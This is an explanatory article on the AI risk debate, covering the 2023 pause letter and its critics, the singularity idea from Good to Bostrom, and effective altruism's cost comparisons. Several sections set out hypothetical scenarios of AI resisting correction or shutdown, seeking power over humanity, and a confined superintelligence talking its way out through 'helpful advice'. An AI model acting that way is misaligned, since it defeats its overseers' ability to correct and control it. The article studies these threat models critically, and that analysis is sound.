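# The singularity, effective altruism and longtermism in the debate over AI risk, and the case for putting present harms first

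## What the dispute is about

The debate over AI risk is about which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) deserve attention first. Some researchers prioritize the damage AI systems already do, such as discriminatory decisions, fraud and surveillance, while others prioritize the possibility that more capable systems will one day kill or disempower a large part of humanity. Three ideas have shaped the worry about catastrophe: the technological singularity, a hypothetical break in human history caused by very fast improvement in AI; effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good; and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Critics call the worry speculative and say it diverts research, money and lawmaking from people whom AI is hurting now.

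Researchers had argued about this for several years before the wider public noticed, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary*. The argument became public in the spring of 2023 with an open letter, a reply to it and a one-sentence statement.

### The exchange of 2023

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, whose founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Fortune (2023), published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest language model, then about two weeks old. If the laboratories would not stop, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols,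 and it also called for new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, audits, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it did not mean to halt AI research in general or to ban products already on the market. In all, 31,810 people signed the letter.

In giving its reasons, the institute asked whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, whether to automate fulfilling jobs, and whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". One footnote cited both *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models.

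The "Stochastic Parrots" team rejected the campaign in a statement published on 31 March on the website of DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute. They supported some of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. But they called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary and placed them at the centre of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism". They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. That overstates the case on synthetic media, since the letter includes a warning about propaganda and a call for watermarks. The criticism is fair on labour and data, because the letter contains nothing about the workers who filter a model's outputs or the artists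 whose work companies took.

The authors wanted regulation that makes companies disclose their training data and model architectures and holds them accountable for what their products do. They also wanted the people most affected, such as immigrants and gig workers, to have a say. Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters for *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

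On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk*. In one sentence, the signatories ask that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) that hundreds of executives and academics had signed, and also asked in the headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. No leader of Meta signed, the Center for AI Safety noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

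The sentence does not call for a pause or explain how extinction would happen, so people with quite different views could sign it. In the press release, the center also said it was crucial to address the harms people were already experiencing. Critics were not satisfied, and *Nature* argued in an editorial that year that talk of a hypothetical doomsday distracts from the real risks of today's AI.

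### Harms, catastrophes and the two communities

Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do: discriminatory decisions, deepfakes (fabricated images, video or sound of real people), fraud, surveillance and poor working conditions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, calls actual harm an "AI incident" and potential harm an "AI hazard" in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). Its list of harms, in *Name it to tame it*, includes injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A fault in a welfare agency's software is an incident if it wrongly cuts off a family's payments, and a hazard if a clerk finds it before anyone loses money.

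An AI catastrophe is a future event in which AI, through misuse or loss of control, kills or disempowers a large part of humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes both routes. In a case of misuse, people do the harm, for instance by using a model's expert knowledge to make a deadly pathogen, and the model need not be all-powerful. Loss of control would begin with a system whose makers had specified its goal badly. The system would resist correction, because being switched off or given a new goal would prevent it from reaching its current one, and it would be capable enough to succeed. The loss-of-control scenario usually presupposes human-level AI or even superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually all domains.

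Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed a third of humanity would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. The philosopher Toby Ord also includes dystopias such as a permanent worldwide tyranny, which could count even if it killed few people. Swoboda and colleagues restrict the term to extinction because that is what most people in the AI debate have in mind, and they criticise writers on both sides for using "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. Bristow and colleagues add that AI ethics researchers also use "existential" for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. A probability of "existential risk" therefore means little unless the outcome is specified.

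The usual formal tool for comparing a certain harm with an uncertain one is expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose that a vaccination programme would certainly save 100,000 lives, and that a safeguard on AI would remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of an event that kills all 8 billion people. The safeguard would save 800,000 lives in expectation, eight times as many as the vaccines. If the chance is one in a million, the figure falls to 8,000, less than a tenth as many as the vaccines. People can dispute both the probability and whose lives to count.

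Two research communities have formed around these concerns. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the AI ethics community as working on fairness, accountability, transparency and the immediate social effects of algorithms, and as drawing on critical theory and the social study of science. The AI safety community works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), control and catastrophic risks. It goes back to the work of Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and effective altruism has influenced it heavily.

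Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI ethics or AI safety from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Judged by keywords, 2,959 were purely about ethics, 2,874 were purely about safety, and only 609 mixed the two. They also found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Their method probably inflates that figure somewhat, because they classify authors by their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. The count of mixed papers does not have this problem, but it depends on a good choice of keywords.

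The names of the communities are not much help to a newcomer. Many safety researchers would agree that AI safety means any work to prevent harm from AI, which would include work on bias and privacy. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that in practice these researchers tend to use the name only for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. "Ethics" is also unclear, since longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy. Bristow and colleagues also object to "near term" as a label for problems like discrimination, which will persist for the foreseeable future.

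Official reports draw the same boundary, but not cleanly. Governments set up a series of scientific reports after a 2023 summit on AI safety, and the 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) left these out to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. Yet those emerging risks include scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, which already harm people.

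### Likelihood, future people and attention

People in this debate often treat three separate questions as one. One is how likely a catastrophe is, and how near. This question concerns the probabilities in the expected-value calculation, and evidence about the technology can help answer it.

How much future people count is a moral question, and the answer affects how bad extinction would be. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation from existing. Someone who gives those later lives equal weight will judge the loss to be far larger than someone who counts only the living, even if they agree on the probability of extinction.

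Another question is whether discussion of AI catastrophe takes attention and resources away from present harms. The claim that it does is known as the distraction argument. This claim is about what newspapers and parliaments focus on and how research budgets are spent, and answering the other two questions does not settle it. Whether or not warnings of catastrophe are correct, they could draw resources away from work on present harms or leave that work unaffected.

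Within a single page, the "Stochastic Parrots" authors called digital minds imaginary, called longtermism dangerous, and warned against distraction from present harms. A reader can accept any one of these charges and reject the other two.

There is some evidence, from speakers on one podcast, that the dispute over existential risk from AI is mostly about likelihood. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair differed. Of these root disagreements, 40.1% were over causal claims, 25.7% over forecasts and 11.1% over values.

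It is less clear how far this applies to the 2023 dispute. The podcast leans towards science and technology, and the comparison is between AI optimists and pessimists, not between AI ethics and AI safety. It would barely capture the views of someone who thinks extinction is the wrong subject. Bristow and colleagues, who compare the two communities, find that they differ in their values as well as in their estimates of the odds. They say AI safety research expresses mainly utilitarian values, which put the interests of the greatest number first and include future generations, while AI ethics research gives priority to the people who carry most of the burdens now.

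### What "remote" can mean

Critics often describe AI catastrophe as remote. The word can mean that an event is far off in time, improbable, or unlike anything yet observed, and an event can be remote in only one of these senses. The Sun will almost certainly make the Earth uninhabitable, but not for about a billion years. A large asteroid strike next year is very improbable, though craters show that such strikes happen. In the second week of July 1945, the first atomic explosion was days away and the bomb's builders had good reason to expect it to work, but nothing like it had ever happened.

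So an argument about one sense does not settle the others. Evidence that superintelligence is fifty years away does not show that it will be harmless when it comes. A risk that looks negligible over a few decades may look serious over a longer period. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that came out of effective altruism, reports in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe in the next thousand years. The lack of a precedent makes a probability hard to estimate but does not make it low. If an AI system misbehaves in a way that researchers had only predicted, the behaviour then has a precedent, but the date and the odds of a catastrophe remain uncertain.

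### The ideas and the positions

The singularity, effective altruism and longtermism are different kinds of thing, though critics sometimes treat them as a single creed. The technological singularity is a forecast that AI will improve AI, with each improved system better at making the next (recursive self-improvement). This would lead to an intelligence explosion, a very fast and accelerating growth in AI ability that would mark a break in human history. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good and then act on the answer. Longtermism is the moral view that the long-term future is a key priority or, in its strong form, the main one.

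People can hold any one of these views without the others. A computer scientist can expect an intelligence explosion and have no interest in charity. An effective altruist can give only to malaria prevention, and a longtermist can think nuclear war is a greater threat than AI.

The dispute has more than two sides. Some people put AI catastrophe first because of the number of future lives at stake, while others want much the same policies for the sake of people alive today and take no particular view of the far future. Defenders of putting present harms first think research, money and law should give priority to documented damage, and many also argue that attention to catastrophic risk distracts from it. Technical sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun consider the catastrophic risks overstated, and manageable through gradual development. Accelerationists want AI to advance faster.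 Other critics, among them AI ethics researchers such as Gebru and, in 2026, the Trump administration, object to the movements more than to the claims about risk. Some researchers, such as Harding and Kirk-Giannini, refuse to choose between present and future risks, and would judge every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits.

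## The technological singularity: where the idea came from and how the argument runs

The technological singularity is the oldest of the three ideas. People who worked on the first electronic computers discussed versions of it in the 1950s, half a century before the terms "effective altruism" and "longtermism" existed.

The term "singularity" covers three claims, which Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished in a 2007 essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*. The first is accelerating change, in which technology improves exponentially, so each decade brings more change than the last. The second is that people cannot foresee what will happen once there are minds much smarter than theirs. The third is the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at a growing pace.

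Each claim needs its own evidence. Decades of falling computer prices support the claim of accelerating change, but they are not evidence that an AI could redesign itself. The limit to prediction could hold even if superhuman minds arrived slowly and never improved themselves. The claims can also conflict. A writer who extends a price curve to 2045 and describes life in that year is attempting something that believers in a limit to prediction consider impossible.

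### From von Neumann to Vinge

Ulam (1958) used the word "singularity" in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician and computer pioneer, who had died the year before. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves wildly, so the phrase came naturally to both men. Ulam gave the conversation one sentence and did not record who said what. The passage describes accelerating change and something like a limit to prediction, but it does not mention intelligent machines or an intelligence explosion.

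In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, proposed how this could happen. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a machine good enough at design could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow.

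Three years later, Good (1962) set out the argument step by step in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance faster than ever, and human scientists might have to accept a lesser role.

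The version of the argument that people quote comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a sound guess about the direction of the field, since today's language models are neural networks.

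Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's mechanism with Ulam's word. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) traces today's extinction warnings back to this piece and quotes Vinge's prediction that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

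A decade later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a symposium sponsored by NASA that there were four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
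- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

All but the biological route depended largely on improvements in hardware, which had been steady for decades. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought enhancing people would probably be easier than building a mind from nothing, and had hoped it would also be safer. But he came to doubt its safety, because enhanced humans would keep the competitive instincts that evolution gave them, while a new kind of mind might be more benign.

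Vinge believed that superhuman minds would quickly create still more intelligent ones, and that nobody could predict what would happen after the first ones arrived. In 1995 he told *Wired*, in remarks archived by Elon University, that this unpredictability was the reason for the name "singularity". He also noted that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary technical progress by the term. Vinge thought that progress without superhuman intelligence would bring only a glut of riches.

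### Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil's singularity is a period in which technology changes so fast, and so deeply, that it transforms human life irreversibly. The amount of computation a dollar could buy had grown exponentially for about a century, through several kinds of hardware, and he expected this to continue. People underestimate such growth because they picture it as a straight line. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty. Kurzweil extrapolated from such trends to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He too expected machines to improve their own designs, but he based the dates on accelerating change.

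In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to bring the singularity about sooner. Within months he began to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to making AI "friendly". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk that an intelligence explosion ends in catastrophe. The institute pursued this aim through research, education and conferences, and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

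| Author | Main claim | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Ulam, on a conversation with von Neumann | Accelerating change, with a hint of a limit to prediction | None |
| Good | Intelligence explosion | 1978; in 1965, probably before the end of the century |
| Vinge | Intelligence explosion and a limit to prediction | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Kurzweil | Accelerating change | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity in 2045 |

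Yudkowsky belongs in the same group as Good because the institute's work was about the intelligence explosion, and that work made sense only if people could predict enough about the outcome to influence it.

### Chalmers's argument

Good's argument takes up a few lines and leaves much unsaid. The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt it in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). In Chalmers's notation, AI is machine intelligence at human level or above, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

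1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers allows centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after", so his claim about timing is much weaker than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create further ones, such as a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate prevention. A successful worldwide ban would count as a defeater, so it would not refute the argument.

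For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it on a computer. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method they can extend, say by adding computing power or improving an algorithm, the same method should take them past human level. Having children also creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot extend that method to produce superhuman intelligence.

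The argument depends most on the third premise, which requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. The 73rd successor is then more than a thousand times as intelligent as the first machine. But if each gain is only half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who did not. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries remained.

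### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked how fast the change would be once machines had reached roughly human level. The answer is a ratio:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. It can come from the system's developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The formula is close to a definition, so the prediction comes from Bostrom's reasons for expecting high optimisation power and low recalcitrance at the same time.

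Bostrom gives several cases in which recalcitrance might be low. If the first human-level AI were an emulation of a human brain, getting it to run at all would be very hard, but engineers might then find quick ways to simplify and speed it up. A system that had learned from a small database could improve by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds such cases plausible, but doubts that the gains would last long enough for an intelligence explosion.

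The speed of growth depends on how effort and recalcitrance change as intelligence rises. If both stay constant, intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If the system does the work itself, so that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays the same. If recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, each doubling is quicker than the last.

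An example of this last case starts with outside researchers who, by themselves, would double a system's intelligence every 18 months. The system then begins to contribute as much as they do. If its intelligence (I) at that moment is 1, and recalcitrance falls in proportion as intelligence rises, then

dI/dt = k × I × (1 + I), where k = (ln 2)/18 per month.

In the brackets, the 1 stands for the researchers' constant effort and the I for the system's own. The first doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Intelligence has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, and at month 18 the solution is infinite. Thorstad reports essentially these figures from Bostrom's model. This growth is called hyperbolic, and it has a singularity in the mathematical sense.

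No machine can be infinitely intelligent, so the equation has to fail before month 18. The important question is how far intelligence has risen by then. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. Bostrom did not take infinity literally either, but he thought it highly likely that the step to superintelligence would take between minutes and years.

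### From an explosion to danger

Intelligence alone would not make a machine dangerous, so the argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous also relies on two theses that Bostrom named in a 2012 paper. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could have the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and its intelligence would not make it care about people instead. If the thesis is right, being able to cure every disease would not guarantee that a machine was wise enough to be kind. The thesis implies only that intelligence does not rule out bad goals, not that they are likely.

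The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Whether an agent's goal is to make paperclips or to prove theorems, it will do better if it stays switched on, keeps that goal unchanged, improves its own abilities and acquires resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours, because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

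Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a detailed version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The argument is that by 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable price and will have strong incentives to do so. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans, and this will grow until all of humanity is disempowered, which will be an existential catastrophe. None of these premises involves an intelligence explosion, so a person can reject the singularity and still accept the argument for danger. An explosion would make events move faster, leaving people less time to notice a mistake and correct it.

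Thorstad objects that instrumental convergence, as Bostrom states it, is too weak for this purpose. An agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goal, let alone pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Most people would find more money useful, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. Thorstad put Russell's case to the language model GPT-4o, which answered that it would not infect everybody with tumours and gave the right moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models can recognise a badly specified goal, but much weaker evidence about what an agent will do while pursuing one.

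Good worried about control from the start. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. In 1965 he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good proposed an association for dealing with the dangers.

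Good nevertheless opens the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Barrat found that Good had reversed this view by 1998. In a biographical note for an award, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

Vinge had reached a similar view by considering how people might keep control. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge replied with a thought experiment about a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, and so does a year of thinking in about half a minute of their time. Sooner or later, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that led to its release. Vinge argued that building rules into the machine would fail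 too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. Vinge's argument about confinement depends on a very large gap in speed. His other two arguments, like Good's late pessimism, depend on competition between people, and they apply to much less capable machines.

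### The early dates and 2026

The earliest predicted dates, 1978 and the end of the twentieth century, passed without anything like the machine Good had described. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and in 1993 Vinge named definite years so that nobody could accuse him of moving the date.

As of December 2026, Vinge's period has four years left, and Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is three years away. Bostrom (1997) made a case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, which leaves about seven years. No machine yet meets Good's definition, which requires surpassing people in all intellectual activities.

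AI has come very far in some activities. Klainerman recounts that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it together. A month later the company released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts across mathematics. Many younger mathematicians now wonder whether the career is still worth pursuing, and their situation is not far from Good's prediction that human scientists would take a back seat.

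Some systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman thinks such systems are still far from a self-sustaining process and expects humans to keep supplying the major new ideas.

Vinge also predicted that if the singularity was not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. That did not happen on his schedule. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, according to Thorstad, although many forecasters think this trend is ending or has ended. Its long continuation supports accelerating change, but neither it nor the failure of Good's predicted dates shows whether machines can take over the work of improving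 themselves.

By 2025 the heads of AI companies were using Vinge's language. In February of that year Elon Musk, who runs xAI, declared, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." In June Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." A black hole's event horizon is the boundary beyond which nothing can return. Klainerman takes the phrase to mean that a system capable of improving itself without human help has arrived, and denies that one has. Altman may have meant something milder. His essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, describes a gradual change in which wonders soon become routine. That is closer to Kurzweil's accelerating change than to the runaway process that Good and Vinge feared.

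## Effective altruism and how it came to give AI priority

Effective altruism grew out of an argument about famine relief. By November 1971 a cyclone, a civil war and constant poverty had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Britain was one of the more generous donors, but it had given less than £15 million, and its share of the cost of developing the Concorde airliner already exceeded £275 million.

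In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer asked what ordinary people in rich countries ought to do about suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care. He assumed that such suffering and death are bad, and added the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a death.

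Few people object to the principle until they see what follows from it. It applies regardless of distance or how many others could help, so a starving stranger in Bengal has the same claim on us as the child in the pond. Singer considers a donor who gives only £5 because that would be enough if everyone gave the same. The reasoning fails because not everyone gives £5, so a larger gift would prevent more suffering. Singer concludes that such giving is a duty, though most people would call it charity, and that it is wrong to buy clothes just to look well dressed when the money could feed someone.

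The usual objection to Singer's principle is that it is too demanding. Singer replied that the way people ordinarily judge one another does not show that the principle is false. He also offered a weaker version, which requires a sacrifice only when nothing morally significant is lost, and thought even this version would transform society.

He conceded that people may know better how to help a neighbour than a stranger, which would be a reason to help the neighbour first. But he thought relief organisations had solved this problem by stationing expert observers where famines occur. That was optimistic, since decades later few donors had a good way to find out which organisations did the most with their money.

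### The organisations

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked at a hedge fund, had difficulty choosing charities for their own donations. In 2007 they founded GiveWell to do the research. Charity evaluators at the time focused mostly on overheads, the share of a budget that goes on administration. In The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky explained that this seemed irrelevant because a charity that pays more for talented staff may help far more people. He wanted to know which charity would help the most people per dollar.

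In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* (2026), Singer recalls speaking to the small group of students involved, who had found that some charities are hundreds of times more effective than others. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, named after the approximate number of hours in a working life, to give similar advice about careers. That year the two organisations needed a parent legal entity, which they named the Centre for Effective Altruism after a vote, and "effective altruism" became the name of the movement.

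Singer's principle is that people should prevent bad things, but it does not cover which to prevent first. Effective altruists made that their main question.

### Comparing causes

To choose between problems as different as malaria and factory farming, effective altruists look at scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little money and work the problem receives now. Effective altruists often write the relation as a product:

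Good per extra dollar = (good per % of the problem solved) × (% solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

The intermediate units cancel, leaving good per dollar. Suppose two diseases each kill 100,000 people a year, and a 1% increase in spending on either would prevent 500 deaths. If the world spends $1 billion a year on the first disease, the increase costs $10 million, or $20,000 per life saved. If it spends $10 million on the second, the increase costs $100,000, or $200 per life saved. The diseases are equally deadly and equally tractable, but money does a hundred times as much good against the neglected one. A problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to solve it, however, so a low budget is not by itself a reason to spend more.

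Comparisons of this kind offend many people. A hostile New Republic article of October 2026 gives the example of a charity that spends $10,000 a week on finding work for former prisoners. According to the article, the same money spent on mosquito nets could save as many as eight lives a week, so a strict effective altruist might regard the programme as harmful. (On GiveWell's current figures, it would save about two.) MacAskill has responded to this kind of objection in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, an interview with the political theorist Yascha Mounk. He accepts that people may also give out of gratitude or loyalty to a cause, but says that helping the world impartially should be part of what moves them, especially if they live in a rich country.

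### A malaria charity and an AI grant

A net that protects a child from malarial mosquitoes costs about $6. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation at $5,500, for grants made between 2022 and 2024. Saving a life costs as much as roughly 900 nets because most children who receive a net would have survived without it.

The $5,500 is an estimate too. GiveWell (2017) warns that it relies on informed guesses, for instance about whether a programme works as well in ordinary use as it did in the original study, and says it does not take such figures literally. In 2011 its researchers checked a published estimate for another health programme and found errors that had changed the figure by a factor of about 100. Costs also vary by place. GiveWell (2021) describes two grants for malaria medicine in March 2024, at about $3,500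 per life in Nigeria and $6,500 in Togo. But people can count nets and survey households, and many studies have measured the effect of nets on child deaths.

The critical essay *against longtermism* quotes an assumption by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill that $1 billion of well-chosen grants might reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, or one chance in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the grants would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, not counting future generations. If the same $1 billion could all be spent on bed nets at $5,500 per life, it would save about 182,000 lives, more than twice as many.

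The result depends on the 0.001%, and other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumed reduction in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| 0.001 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| About 0.0023 | About 182,000 | $5,500, the same as nets |
| 0.01 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.1 | 8 million | $125 |

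Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and thinks a $1 billion grant could remove a hundredth of that danger, ends up in the bottom row. Neither number seems extreme to people who worry about AI, but a sceptic could easily choose numbers that lead to the top row. No experiment could show which of them is right, because nobody can observe the same century both with and without the grant.

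Estimates for other catastrophes give some idea of how wide the uncertainty can be. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), cite a study that used three methods to estimate the risk of an extinction-level pandemic in the next hundred years. The results ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, a 12,000-fold difference, even though epidemiologists have centuries of outbreaks to learn from, a record with no equivalent for AI.

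The grant could also do harm, for example by paying for work that makes AI more powerful sooner. The expected number of lives saved would then be negative, and a larger grant would do more harm. Singer's expert observers cannot help here, because they cannot observe a catastrophe that has not happened.

The formula therefore does not favour AI by itself. Effective altruists who put AI first must also believe that the danger is substantial and that money can reduce it, or else count future people, whose numbers would far exceed those in every row of the table.

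### The turn to AI

The people who supplied those beliefs were already close to the movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum for "rationalists", who try to reason more accurately and often discuss probability and AI. The forum shared readers and members with his Singularity Institute. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which for years shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruists and rationalists both liked explicit estimates and were willing to follow an argument to an odd conclusion.

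GiveWell was not persuaded at first. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong and declined to recommend the institute to donors. He doubted both its account of the danger from AI and its ability to reduce that danger.

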